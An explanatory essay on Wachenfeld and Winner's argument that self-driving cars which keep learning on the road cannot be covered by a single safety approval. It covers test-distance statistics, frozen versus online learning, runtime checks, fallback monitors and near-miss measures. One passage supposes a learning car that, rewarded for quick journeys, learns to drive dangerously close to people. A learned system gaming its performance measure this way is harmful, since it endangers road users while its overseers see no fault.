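# Hermann Winner on whether learning autonomous vehicles can be released safely

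## The chapter and the problem of releasing a driverless car

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Learn?* is a book chapter by the German engineers Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner about machine learning in self-driving cars. It appeared in German in 2015 and in English in 2016. They use "autonomous vehicle" to mean a car that drives with nobody on board supervising or correcting it. Human drivers keep learning for years after their driving test, and no examiner checks what they have learned. Wachenfeld and Winner ask whether an autonomous vehicle's software may also keep changing with experience once the car is on the road, or whether all the learning must come before approval.

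Winner took a doctorate in physics at Münster in 1987, on the dynamics of magnetic domains, and then joined the car-parts maker Robert Bosch. According to TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr. rer. nat. Hermann Winner*, he headed the series development of adaptive cruise control there, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. From 2002 he was professor of automotive engineering at the Technical University of Darmstadt and head of its Institute of Automotive Engineering. He shares the chapter's views with its first author, Wachenfeld, who wrote his doctoral thesis, *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (2017), at that institute with Winner as a referee.

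Engineers and social scientists wrote the book in which the chapter appears. Winner edited it with Markus Maurer, Christian Gerdes and Barbara Lenz. It was published in German as *Autonomes Fahren* in 2015 and in English as *Autonomous Driving: Technical, Legal and Social Aspects* a year later. The Daimler und Benz Stiftung, a foundation, funded the work, and the book is free to read. Wachenfeld and Winner also contributed a companion chapter, *The Release of Autonomous Vehicles*, and the argument about learning relies heavily on it. If nobody knows how to show that a driverless car with fixed software is safe, it is even harder to show this for a car that rewrites its own software.

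### What a release rests on today

Release is the decision to allow a vehicle into production and use after it has passed the required tests. The requirements come from customers, technical standards and the law. One legal requirement is type approval, an authority's certificate that a type of vehicle meets the rules. The certificate applies to thousands of cars that inspectors never drive, on the assumption that they match the one tested.

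Wachenfeld and Winner describe four kinds of car that manufacturers had released by the mid-2010s. The first has no driving automation. The second assists the driver with one task, such as keeping the distance or keeping the lane, and the third combines both tasks while the driver watches. The fourth intervenes in emergencies. Electronic stability control, for example, brakes individual wheels in a skid, and an emergency brake acts when a human could no longer react in time. In every case the tests centre on controllability, meaning that a driver can handle the vehicle and can correct or override what the automation does. The tests examine the car and assume that the driver is competent.

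That assumption saves an enormous amount of work. If a test driver handles a set of sample situations, the manufacturer concludes that any licensed driver will handle those and the untested ones too. The driving licence supports this inference because Germany issues one only to people who have reached a minimum age, are physically and mentally fit to drive, have no record of serious or repeated offences, have taken lessons and have passed a theory and a practical test.

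Without a driver, that inference no longer holds. Wachenfeld and Winner think a machine would find the licence requirements on age, fitness and eyesight harder to meet than the examination itself, because these requirements stand in for things no examiner tests: hundreds of thousands of kilometres as a road user, social behaviour learned by living among people, and trained perception and reflexes. They knew of no valid way to test a technical system for such abilities. The customary road test also loses some of its value, because it has a person in the driver's seat, ready to intervene. The finished product will have no such person, and other road users may behave differently when they see one.

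Solutions from other kinds of transport did not transfer to driverless cars. Nuremberg already had a driverless underground line, but trains run in a closed space under outside monitoring, whereas roads are open to everybody. Airliners also operate in a closed, monitored space, in a sense, and they still carry pilots.

### The approval trap

Wachenfeld and Winner calculate how far a manufacturer would have to drive an autonomous car if it still used the existing method and tried to prove by driving that the car is no more dangerous than ordinary traffic. They count fatal accidents, as the worst case. German police recorded 3,375 of these in 2012, when the country's vehicles covered 709 billion kilometres, an average of one fatal accident every 210 million kilometres.

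That figure is an average, and accidents do not keep to averages. To allow for chance, the authors use the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare and independent events:

P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

Here k is the number of accidents during the test, and λ is the expected number, which is the test distance divided by the car's average distance between accidents. Suppose two cars are each driven for 420 million kilometres. One is as safe as ordinary traffic, so λ is 2, and it has a 14% chance of finishing with no fatal accident. The other is an autonomous car that is twice as safe, so λ is 1, and it has a 37% chance of having exactly one. The less safe car can therefore finish a test of this length with fewer fatal accidents.

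To guard against that, Wachenfeld and Winner set the customary limit of 5% on the chance that a car worse than ordinary traffic passes the test. If the test permits no fatal accidents, it must cover three times the average distance between fatal accidents in ordinary traffic, or 630 million kilometres, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Completing that distance without a fatal accident shows, at 95% confidence, that the car is no worse than ordinary traffic.

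The catch is that good cars fail as well. One exactly as safe as ordinary traffic has the same 5% chance of passing. For an even chance, the expected number of accidents over the test must drop to about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), and 3 divided by 0.69 is roughly 4.3. The manufacturer would need a car more than four times as safe as human drivers merely to have a coin-toss chance of proving it no worse. A more forgiving test helps the car and lengthens the drive, as the same formula shows:

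| Fatal accidents permitted | Distance needed | Safety needed for an even chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 billion km | 4.3 times average |
| 1 | 1.0 billion km | 2.8 times average |
| 3 | 1.6 billion km | 2.1 times average |
| 5 | 2.2 billion km | 1.9 times average |

Wachenfeld and Winner calculate that a car about twice as safe as human drivers needs at least 2.1 billion test kilometres. Mercedes-Benz reported 36 million test kilometres before it released its 2009 E-Class, and even that was expensive. A thousand test cars, each covering 100,000 kilometres a year, would need 21 years to drive 2.1 billion. Motorway driving requires a longer test, 6.62 billion kilometres, because people drive more safely there. On German motorways, there was one fatal accident for every 662 million kilometres driven.

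This is the "approval trap": existing test methods make it unaffordable to prove an autonomous vehicle safe, however safe it may be.

The authors call their calculation a theoretical exercise on freely chosen assumptions, meant to show the size of the problem. They also deny that "no worse than today" is a necessary standard. In their view, society has to settle on an acceptable ratio of the risk a technology adds to the risk it removes, and people sometimes accept a ratio above one. Motorcyclists do so for the pleasure of riding, and they bear most of the extra danger themselves. The accepted ratio can also differ between countries and change over time, as it did for nuclear power. The 2.1 billion kilometres are therefore the distance needed for one particular kind of certainty, not a legal requirement, and the figure depends heavily on the choice to count fatal accidents.

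### Ways out, and how far they have led

Wachenfeld and Winner see three ways of avoiding the trap, and expect to need all of them.

Stepwise introduction means gradually extending speed, area of use and degree of automation, so that each release can reuse functions that earlier ones have already covered. A developer would start with motorway traffic jams, which are slow and orderly, but a statistical proof of safety would be shorter in a setting where humans crash often, because the vehicle would be compared with a poorer human record.

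Manufacturers could also cut the number of test cases by concentrating on critical situations and assuming that a car which handles those will handle easier ones. This requires a valid measure of how critical a situation is, which the authors did not have. The remaining option is to move tests from the road to proving grounds and simulation, or to replace some of them with mathematical proof. But simulation results are reliable only if the models are accurate, and checking the models requires real driving.

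The problem was still unsolved when Winner gave his last lecture, "How will autonomous driving escape the approval trap?", in September 2021 (TU Darmstadt, *Farewell of Prof. Winner*, 2021). That same year, Steimle, Weber and Maurer adopted the term "approval trap" in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021). They agreed that proof by distance takes too much time and money for cars whose drivers may stop watching the road. They listed alternatives being developed, including scenario-based testing, formal verification and silent testing, in which new software runs in a car without controlling it. But the number of scenarios grows quickly. One calculation they cited gave 10³¹ possible test cases for a single example set, and 120 million even after a method was applied to reduce their number.

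*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) comes from Winner's old institute. His successor, Steven Peters, is a co-author, and the supplier Continental provided funding. The paper starts from the same Poisson test, in which the shortest test distance is −ln(α)/A, where α is the tolerated chance of passing a bad system and A is the accepted rate of harm. At α = 0.05, this gives the same three intervals as Wachenfeld and Winner. The paper then rates ten ways to shorten the drive, one of which is to accept less certainty.

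One method estimates how often an emergency brake will fire without cause. Engineers count how often the system wrongly predicts a collision, which happens more frequently, and separately estimate how often such a prediction leads to braking. Another method extrapolates from near misses to collisions. But Betschinske and colleagues found that none of the ten approaches was both broadly accepted and fully worked out, so an authority could not simply adopt one. They also found none that could replace road testing altogether. Scenario-based testing, the field's favourite, still lacks an agreed threshold for how much coverage is enough.

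The American robotaxi operator Waymo has driven far enough for statistics on its safety to start being useful. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a human driver. By the German figure for 2012, that is a little over two intervals between fatal accidents, and even the shortest test, which permits no fatal accident, requires three. The roads differ, so this is only a comparison of scale. The results are already clear for more frequent accidents. At the rate of human drivers in the same areas, there would have been nearly sixty crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Waymo's cars were in about three, a reduction of 95%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo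 and 4.06 for human drivers.

The old difficulty remains with smaller samples. Waymo (2026) reported no serious crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, compared with about 1.2 expected for a typical driver. By the Poisson formula, a typical driver would also have no serious crash over that distance 30% of the time, so the clean record proves little by itself. The evidence on serious crashes is strong when five areas are pooled.

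However, these figures arrived after the cars were in service, and Waymo itself describes them as retrospective. Waymo judges beforehand whether its system is ready by using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Wachenfeld had expected this order in his thesis. He concluded that statistical proof by real driving is not economically feasible before mass use, so the cars must enter traffic while their safety is still uncertain. He proposed limiting their use at first, watching what happens and adjusting the limits as the evidence grows. This eases the trap by moving part of the proof to after release, and it leaves society to decide how much harm it will tolerate in the meantime.

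These kilometres count as evidence only if they represent the car now on the road. Wachenfeld and Winner mention that varying the system would mean driving the test kilometres again, though they leave this out of their calculation. Their formula assumes a single accident rate, λ, throughout the test, and altered software may have a different rate. Betschinske and colleagues similarly warn that even small changes in architecture or function can change a system's behaviour so much that data from earlier vehicles no longer represent it. A manufacturer faces this problem with every software update. If a car learned from every trip, the problem would arise after every trip, and the 2.1 billion test kilometres would have been driven by an earlier version of the system.

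## Learning before release and learning on the road

Wachenfeld and Winner take their definition of machine learning from the American computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. ALVINN, an early research project on automatic steering, is an example. The task T was to keep a vehicle on its path within the lane. The experience E was a set of camera images, 30 by 32 pixels each, and the steering angle a human driver had chosen for each one. A small neural network learned to link the 960 pixels to one of 30 curvatures. The obvious performance measure P is how closely the network's steering matched the human's.

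Improvement in this sense is an average, so a program can get better at T as a whole while getting worse at some of the tasks in it. P also covers only what the developers thought to measure. The definition doesn't specify when the program gains its experience, which may all happen before the car goes on sale or continue for as long as the car drives.

Mitchell listed three circumstances in which machine learning had proved useful, and Wachenfeld and Winner find all of them in driving. Data are abundant, because more cars carry more and better sensors. Nobody understands human perception and decision-making in traffic well enough to write them as rules. Conditions on the road keep changing.

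Automation also removes a driver who learns from experience. A novice must think through an unfamiliar situation, later recognises it and applies a rule, and eventually reacts without thinking. Research cited in the chapter found that accident risk per kilometre falls with age until drivers are between 40 and 50, partly because they gain experience. The authors would like cars to make up for the loss of this learning, and perhaps to adapt to their owners' tastes as well.

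Abundant data and a poor understanding of human driving are reasons to use machine learning, but training before release is enough for both. The reasons to let a car keep learning afterwards are that conditions change, there is no longer a human driver who learns, and people have different tastes.

### Who catches the error

Machine learning was already common in other products when the chapter appeared. Wachenfeld and Winner explain why that success does not carry over to driverless cars by ranking systems according to the consequences of failure.

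| Kind of system | Example | What stands between an error and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not relevant to safety | Speech recognition for a car's entertainment system | Errors harm nobody |
| Decision support | Dosage suggestions for an anaesthetist | The anaesthetist can reject the suggestion |
| Monitoring and diagnosis | Fault warnings for industrial machinery | Somebody may notice the fault without the warning |
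| Supervised automation | Traffic-jam assistant | The driver watches and corrects |
| Unsupervised automation | Autonomous vehicle | Nothing outside the system |

Suppose a steering assistant makes a dangerous error every 1,000 kilometres, and the driver corrects 999 of every 1,000 errors. One error per million kilometres then goes uncorrected. Without the driver, the same software would be a thousand times as dangerous. A good record in supervised use therefore reflects the software and the driver together, and is weak evidence of how safe the software is alone. The driver's correction rate is also hard to hold constant, since people supervise less well as automation takes over more of the task.

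The learned steering and airbag systems that Wachenfeld and Winner cite came from research studies, and the researchers did not claim that the systems could be used unsupervised. One airbag classifier learned from 40 recorded accidents. Researchers can accept the risk of such experiments because they control the conditions or put a trained test driver in the car.

### A model that stops learning

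With learning in development, engineers collect data, train a model, check the result and then leave the model unchanged. Computer scientists also call this offline or batch learning. The car may record its trips after release, but the recordings do not change the model that is driving it.

Engineers call the result a time-invariant system. The car's action a is given by a = f(x), where x is everything the car takes in and the rule f stays the same. The car may still behave differently each time it passes the same corner, because x can include a memory of the last few seconds. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, describes a model that combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. Clearing that memory at the end of a trip does not change f.

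Because f is fixed, test results still apply to the car months later. The known methods of verification (does the system meet its specification?) and validation (does it do what real use requires?) therefore remain valid in principle. In practice, the approval trap applies to frozen systems too, and learned systems are also harder to check. A tester can look for mistakes by reading a small decision tree or a short list of rules, but not by reading the numbers inside a neural network. Testing every input is infeasible even for ALVINN. If each of its 960 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2⁹⁶⁰ possible images, or about 10²⁸⁹.

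Wachenfeld and Winner list four countermeasures from the researcher Clemens Otte. They say that each restricts what machine learning can achieve but don't explain how, though the drawbacks are easy to identify.

Developers can divide a problem with many variables into submodels with few, which experts can inspect one at a time. This division misses any effect that depends on variables in different submodels, and it has also proved awkward to maintain. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry built separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, and calls the result "modular spaghetti". Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models.

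Developers can also compare the learned component with a reference solution they already trust. But they turn to learning mostly where they have no good solution of their own. Where they do have one, they must work out whether each difference between the two is a mistake by the learned component or an improvement.

Limits on values keep inputs, outputs and internal states within set ranges, such as those found in the training data. A limit can depend on other variables. For example, the largest permitted steering angle can shrink as speed rises. The car needs a fallback for when an input falls outside its range. The ranges can also give a false sense of safety, because the training data may include fog and a low sun but never both together.

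Limits on how quickly a value can rise or fall prevent a single misread image from turning the steering wheel sharply, but they may also prevent a sudden swerve needed to avoid hitting a child.

### A car that keeps learning

In learning in operation, also called online learning, the car updates f from experience while it is in use. Each new rule comes from the old rule and the latest experience e:

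fₜ₊₁ = U(fₜ, eₜ)

Here U is the learning procedure. The testers examined f₀, the rule the car had when it left the factory, but after some months the car drives by a different rule. Wachenfeld and Winner call such a system time-variant or experience-variant.

Since U never changes, the car and its learning procedure together form one fixed system that somebody could test. But the test would have to cover every sequence of experiences the car might have, and every situation it might meet after each sequence. Whether this is possible depends on how much U can change the car.

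Adaptive transmission control adjusts a car's gear changes while the car is in use, for instance to suit the way its owner drives. It strictly meets the definition of learning in operation, but Wachenfeld and Winner leave it out of their argument because it adapts only a few parameters within narrow limits, so developers can check it before release. If it had three parameters with ten settings each, a manufacturer could test all thousand combinations. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights has far too many combinations to test this way.

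A car that adopts its owner's driving style could fall on either side. If it picks a following distance between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, and the manufacturer has tested that whole range, it resembles the gearbox. If it keeps retraining the network that plans its manoeuvres until the passenger has no more complaints, nobody knows beforehand what else will change. An impatient owner might teach it to pull out into smaller gaps.

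Waymo says that it updates its maps continuously and treats them as one more input, like the sensors. On that description the rule is a = f(x, m), where m is the map. A better map changes m but not f, even though the car may then behave differently at a junction, as if it had learned. Release tests can cover wrong or outdated maps just as they cover dirty cameras. This holds only if the map does no more than describe the road. If it also contained an instruction to brake late at a certain bend, because the car had done so without trouble on earlier trips, that instruction would be part of f, despite being stored in the map.

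A software update that the manufacturer tests before installing is another round of learning in development. The data may come from cars on the road, but the training takes place elsewhere, and the car receives another frozen model.

Waymo describes this last arrangement for its own driverless cars. An automated critic flags poor driving in the records of real trips, and the company generates better alternatives and trains on them. It tests the new version in simulation and deploys it only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk. The large models stay off the vehicle, which carries smaller ones trained to imitate them. Waymo does not explicitly say that the weights on board stay fixed during a trip, but it describes improvements reaching the road only through this process. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's driving system as "constantly learning", but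 this learning takes place in the company's development process rather than in the individual car.

The wider industry also described freezing software as its practice in *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper from CLEPA and OICA, the associations of parts suppliers and carmakers. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, praised the paper for its good practice in testing, freezing and deploying software. Learning in operation remains a research subject. *EvoPSF* (2025), which proposes a way to update driving models during use, notes that developers still train most such models offline.

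The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, writes by contrast in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that the AI code in automated vehicles is "neither stable nor fixed" and may rewrite itself after certification. The report grew out of a meeting in January 2023, and this passage relies on a 2018 ITF publication and gives no example of a car that works this way. The description does not match Waymo's account of its own cars. But the ITF's warning agrees with Wachenfeld and Winner that if cars did work this way, the certificate would be for a vehicle that no longer existed.

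### Why one approval is not enough

Wachenfeld and Winner do not number their premises, but their case comes down to these steps:

1. Approval rests on evidence about the system that the developers tested.
2. Learning in operation changes that system.
3. The old evidence applies to the changed system only if somebody shows that the change is harmless.
4. Meanwhile, nobody supervises the car or corrects what it does.
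5. So a single approval cannot cover whatever the car becomes.

The first premise follows from what a release is. Type approval relies on the inferences that a car's test results will still hold years later and that they apply to thousands of other cars of the same type. Learning in operation undermines both. If two identical cars leave the factory and one is driven in Hamburg and the other in an Alpine village, their software will differ by the end of the winter.

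By a rough calculation that is not in the chapter on learning, a single learning car driving 14,000 kilometres a year would need 150,000 years to cover the 2.1 billion kilometres required for the statistical proof. A million identical cars would cover the distance in under two months. If each car had learned separately, however, nobody could simply add their kilometres together, because each car's kilometres would be evidence about a different system.

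The second premise is true by definition, except in cases like the gearbox, where the developers have already tested everything the system can turn into. The fourth premise distinguishes an autonomous vehicle from a car with driver assistance. If an autonomous vehicle's lane-keeping gets worse, nobody is there to notice and switch it off, so the change keeps affecting how the vehicle drives until a technical safeguard or an accident reveals it.

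Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Waymo acts as though it were true, since it says safety-relevant software updates go through the same analysis as the original decision to put the cars on the road.

### Small changes

One objection is that a small change does not invalidate billions of kilometres of evidence. Suppose a car that is exactly as safe as the average driver learns a new way of handling roundabouts, which make up 1% of its distance. If nothing else has changed, the evidence about the other 99% still holds, and only the roundabouts need new tests. The objection is sound to that extent, and it shows that the third premise does not require a complete retest after every change.

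But a small change can still be dangerous. A new habit might affect only one hundredth of the distance a car drives, yet be a hundred times as dangerous as the old one. If accidents had been spread evenly over the distance, the car's overall accident rate would nearly double, to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 times what it was.

It is also hard to know whether the change affects only how the car behaves at roundabouts. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so training on new examples can damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) lists protection against this among the advantages of updating models offline and testing them before deployment. A car that learned on its own would need to make the same check,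 on many situations it had not met recently.

Engineers can contain changes by building the software from separate modules with fixed interfaces. As long as each module meets its specification, they can replace one without proving the whole system safe again. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, accept this but argue that it works less well as modules come to depend on each other. For example, a car's prediction of what other road users will do affects its plan, and its plan affects what they will do. Each module may then pass its own test even though the two together produce bad driving. The move towards fewer, larger models makes it even harder to confine a change.

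Regulators have tried to allow for small changes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises UN guidance under which AI software updates must not "significantly modify certified functions" unless certification resumes. Somebody has to decide whether a change is significant, and nobody has yet examined a change that a car made by itself last night. The objection therefore narrows the conclusion without overturning it. One approval can cover changes whose effects the developers have bounded in advance, as they do for the gearbox, but it cannot cover changes merely because they are few or affect few weights.

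### Changing traffic

A frozen model can also become unsafe. If it was trained before rental electric scooters arrived in a city, its training data won't include scooters weaving between lanes. Distribution shift occurs when a system meets inputs unlike those in its training data, and concept drift occurs when the right response to a familiar input changes, as when a new law reverses who has priority. A UN expert group on AI in vehicles includes both in its list of 23 risks, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. *EvoPSF* says that the performance of models trained offline can fall sharply in situations missing from their training data, and gives this as a reason for learning during use.

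This objection is more serious than the one about small changes because it applies to the first premise. An accident rate measured in testing describes a particular car in particular traffic. If the traffic changes, the old evidence loses value even if the software stays the same. Freezing a model doesn't stop traffic from changing, so approval for a car with a frozen model should not last indefinitely either.

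This does not mean that approval can cover a car that learns. Such a car faces the same changes in traffic, and its software changes too. Its learning may offset the effect of the scooters or make it worse, and the original tests cannot show which. The frozen car's failures are at least easier to investigate. Every vehicle with the same software has the same weakness, so a few incidents can expose it, and the operator can keep the whole fleet out of the affected area while engineers train and test a new version.

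The case for learning in operation is strongest where traffic changes faster than a developer can retrain the car. There is time to retrain when scooters spread through a city over months, but not when a police officer waves cars onto the wrong side of the road. However, a car that has to learn that gesture on the spot has only one example to learn from and must respond correctly the first time.

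## How changes could be checked while the car drives

If one approval cannot cover everything a learning car might become, its changes have to be limited beforehand or checked later. Wachenfeld and Winner consider four ways of doing this. Developers can restrict what the car may learn. The car can test each change before adopting it. A second system can watch the driving and take over when something goes wrong, or society can treat the car like a human driver and correct its mistakes afterwards.

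### Keeping changes within tested limits

The most cautious option is to let the car adapt only within a range that developers have already validated, as adaptive transmission control does. The changes then don't need to be evaluated on the road.

This works only while the range stays small. Twelve parameters with ten settings each have a trillion combinations, and a simulator that tested a thousand per second would need about 32 years to test them all. Developers could skip most of the tests if they knew which setting was the most dangerous, but that is not obvious even for following distance. A short gap leaves less room to brake, but other drivers are more likely to cut into a long one. In *Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Tamura, Villegas and colleagues (2013) make the same distinction for adaptive software in general. They write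 that developers can check a system in advance if it switches between a few configurations, but not if it could reach a very large number of states.

A small range of parameters may be enough to suit personal taste, but it does little to help the car adapt to changing traffic, because developers would have to know before release which parameters future changes will require. Wachenfeld and Winner accept that such limits can defeat the purpose of learning in operation. In those cases, changes have to be checked in the car.

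### Checking a change before it takes effect

In runtime verification and validation, the car runs the checks during use that developers normally run before release. Wachenfeld and Winner take the procedure from Tamura and colleagues, who treat adaptation as a loop of observing, analysing, planning and executing. Suppose a car often forces others to brake when it joins a motorway. It observes this in its records, and its analysis links the problem to accelerating too late on the slip road. It then plans a new rule under which it accelerates earlier. Before executing the change, the car tests the new rule against its safety requirements while still driving by the old one. If the new rule fails, the car keeps the old one.

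The test is whether the changed system would stay within its "viability zone", which Tamura and colleagues define as the set of states in which the system's operation is not compromised. Their example is an online shop that adds computing capacity before busy shopping days, and its zone depends on measures such as how many orders it processes in a given time. A car's zone would have to cover many more things, including its speed, its distance from everyone nearby and the grip of the road. The zone also changes with conditions, because a gap that is safe on a dry road may be too short on ice. Tamura and colleagues conclude that an adaptive system must generate new checks automatically as it changes. A car's developers would therefore have to validate the software that generates the checks as well as the software that drives.

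Formal proof would be the most convincing check. Model checking examines every state that a model of the system can reach, and theorem proving derives a property from stated assumptions. Either can show that a fault is absent from the model, which ordinary testing cannot do. But Wachenfeld and Winner expect both methods to reach their limits in traffic. Ten road users, each with a hundred possible positions and ten possible speeds, give 10³⁰ combinations. Unrealistic assumptions are equally a problem. Proving that a moving car will never hit a pedestrian requires assuming that nobody will step out from behind a van two metres ahead, which can happen on a real street.

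The car could instead run the new software in simulated traffic, though Wachenfeld and Winner doubt that production cars have enough computing power. Simulating a million kilometres at an average of 50 km/h would take 200 hours if the simulation ran a hundred times faster than real time. Waymo found its largest models too big for large-scale simulation even in the cloud, and trains smaller ones for it. Its automated critic examines tens of billions of simulated miles. A parked car could run a shorter test overnight, concentrated on critical situations, which might be enough for a new way of joining motorways. An overnight test would be too slow for an unfamiliar gesture from a police officer, because the car needs the new behaviour within seconds.

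### Monitoring with a fallback system

If the car cannot check a change in time, it may drive with a faulty one. Wachenfeld and Winner would then require a monitor that checks the system's state and behaviour for faults, and a redundant system that can take over. Together these do the job of the driver who supervises a traffic-jam assistant.

Control engineers know this arrangement as the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts and a simpler one that is known to be safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation. It therefore suits a car that learns. If the monitor and the simpler controller stay fixed and catch every dangerous command, the original approval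 still holds however the learned part changes, because it rested on the parts that do not learn.

Wachenfeld and Winner therefore expect learning in operation to begin inside a conventional system, where it will only optimise the driving. For example, the conventional system might rule out gaps in traffic below a certain size, and the learned part would choose among the larger ones. Trapp (2025) proposes a similar division in *Resilience Revisited*, with a "safety player" as the last line of defence and a "counter-player" that makes the driving more useful and tries to avoid triggering an intervention.

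The more cautious the monitor is, the less room this leaves for learning. Trapp complains that designers confuse comfortable braking with the hardest braking physically possible, and gives braking distances of 24.1 metres for the first and 9.6 metres for the second. These figures correspond to braking from 50 km/h at about 4 and 10 m/s². A monitor that waits until the shorter distance intervenes far less often, but braking at 10 m/s² requires good tyres and a dry road.

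Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built and tested a safety layer of this kind. A neural network turns camera, lidar and radar readings into a steering command and a command to accelerate or brake. Before the commands reach the car, a guard compares them with five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the nearest command that satisfies all five. For an obstacle moving the same way as the car, the rule requires a distance of at least

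d = v₁² / (2a₁) − v₂² / (2a₂) + v₁ · δ

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the car and the obstacle, a₁ and a₂ are their assumed braking rates, and δ is the delay before the car's brakes act. The car must have room to stop even if the vehicle in front brakes.

The researchers tested the system in a driving simulator on 100 pairs of routes. Each pair contained the same hazard on the same road, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. The guard raised the share of unfamiliar routes that the car completed cleanly from 70.7% to 81.3%, but lowered the share of familiar ones from 93.3% to 92.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. However, the share of routes on which the car fell below the expected speed rose from 72.3% to 92.0%.

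The neural network in this design is frozen, so the experiment did not directly test a car that learns in operation. The result may not carry over to such a car, because the guard gets much of its information, including the detected objects and the planned path, from the network it is guarding. A separate radar check can catch objects that the network does not recognise, but it counts an object as a threat only if it lies near the planned path. If further learning made that path inaccurate, the guard could ignore an obstacle the car was about to hit. The safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) has a similar dependence, since it uses the learned layer's lane detection to decide whether an obstacle is in the way. The paper defends this as an assumption like the one that the brakes will work. That assumption is easier to accept if the lane detector has not changed since it was tested.

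A fallback system also needs a safe action to take. When the planner steered into the oncoming lane, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard could only stop the car, because it cannot plan a route of its own. *Mosaic* (2026), which chooses between a learned and a rule-based planner, uses an emergency stop as the last resort and exempts it from the checks that other manoeuvres must pass. Stopping is usually reasonable in a city street but can be deadly in the fast lane of a motorway. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021), Hawke, E and colleagues, who worked for the British developer Wayve, wrote that simple, interpretable systems can prevent specific kinds of harm but cannot make the broad range of decisions that a neural network can.

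Carmakers have begun to sell cars with two such systems. The chipmaker NVIDIA pairs a learned driving system with a safety-certified conventional one. At a trade show in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that when confidence is low, an evaluator decides that "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system", as reported in TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026). The first car to use this pairing, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, offers driver assistance, so a person still supervises both systems. Waymo, whose cars have no driver, uses a separate onboard layer to check every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. But Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so it is not quite the conventional system that Wachenfeld and Winner had in mind.

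Their architecture is thus now in place, but without the learning it was supposed to make possible. NVIDIA promises to turn every car into a "living, learning machine", yet it trains its models in the cloud and validates them in simulation before they reach the car. In NVIDIA's design, the learned part does the core driving and the conventional system acts as a safeguard, whereas they had expected the learned part to play a modest role.

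### Correcting the car afterwards

Human drivers keep learning without anyone checking each change first. Police checks catch some of their bad habits, and other road users report the most erratic driving. Wachenfeld and Winner consider treating cars the same way. The car would adopt what it learned immediately, and other road users, the police or a special authority would judge the result.

The attraction is that the car would not have to verify its changes alone on a small computer, since the people around it would do part of the checking. Hoppe, Hagemann and colleagues, in *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles*, also raise a question of consistency by asking why society readily licenses people after very few driving lessons, nine hours in their German example, when surveys find so little trust in autonomous vehicles. And if learning on the road did make cars safer, forbidding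 it would also lead to deaths.

Wachenfeld and Winner object that the untested behaviour would already be on the road before anyone judged it. The risk would be higher if nobody could intervene in the meantime. An authority able to switch off a new behaviour remotely would weaken this objection, but it would first have to notice the problem. Police can spot a car that has learned to speed, but they are unlikely to spot one that has become slightly worse at judging oncoming traffic. Even at twice the German average rate of fatal accidents, a car driving 14,000 kilometres a year would have one only about every 7,500 years.

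The comparison with people also fails because a new driver has years of experience of other people and a strong wish to survive, while a learning program has only the performance measure its developers gave it. If that measure rewards quick journeys and records near misses poorly, the car may learn to drive closer to other people and receive no sign that anything is wrong until it hits someone.

### Measuring safe driving without waiting for a crash

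The car therefore needs to recognise unsafe driving before an accident. Runtime verification and validation requires a measure of safe driving to determine whether to accept a change, and a monitor requires one to determine when to activate the fallback system. Harsh braking is easy to detect, and one large American study of everyday driving used decelerations above 0.7 g as a sign of danger. But a car's own movements are not enough to judge safety, since another vehicle can hit it while it is standing still.

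Time to collision takes the other vehicle into account. It is the time until two vehicles touch if neither changes speed:

TTC = x / v

Here x is the distance between them and v is the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind one at 20 m/s, closes the gap at 10 m/s and has a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the car in front is braking, the enhanced version includes the relative acceleration a, meaning the front car's acceleration minus that of the car behind:

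ETTC = (v − √(v² − 2ax)) / a

If the front car brakes at 2 m/s² and the other holds its speed, a is −2, and the result is (10 − √260) / (−2), or about 3.1 seconds. The formula assumes that both accelerations stay constant and needs adjusting if a vehicle stops.

Neither version detects tailgating. If a car is 5 metres behind another and both are travelling at 30 m/s, its time to collision is infinite, because on these assumptions it never reaches the car in front. Time headway, the gap divided by the following car's own speed, does show the danger, since it is only 5 / 30, or 0.17 seconds. Other measures suit other situations, such as junctions, where engineers can record the time between one road user clearing a crossing point and the next one reaching it.

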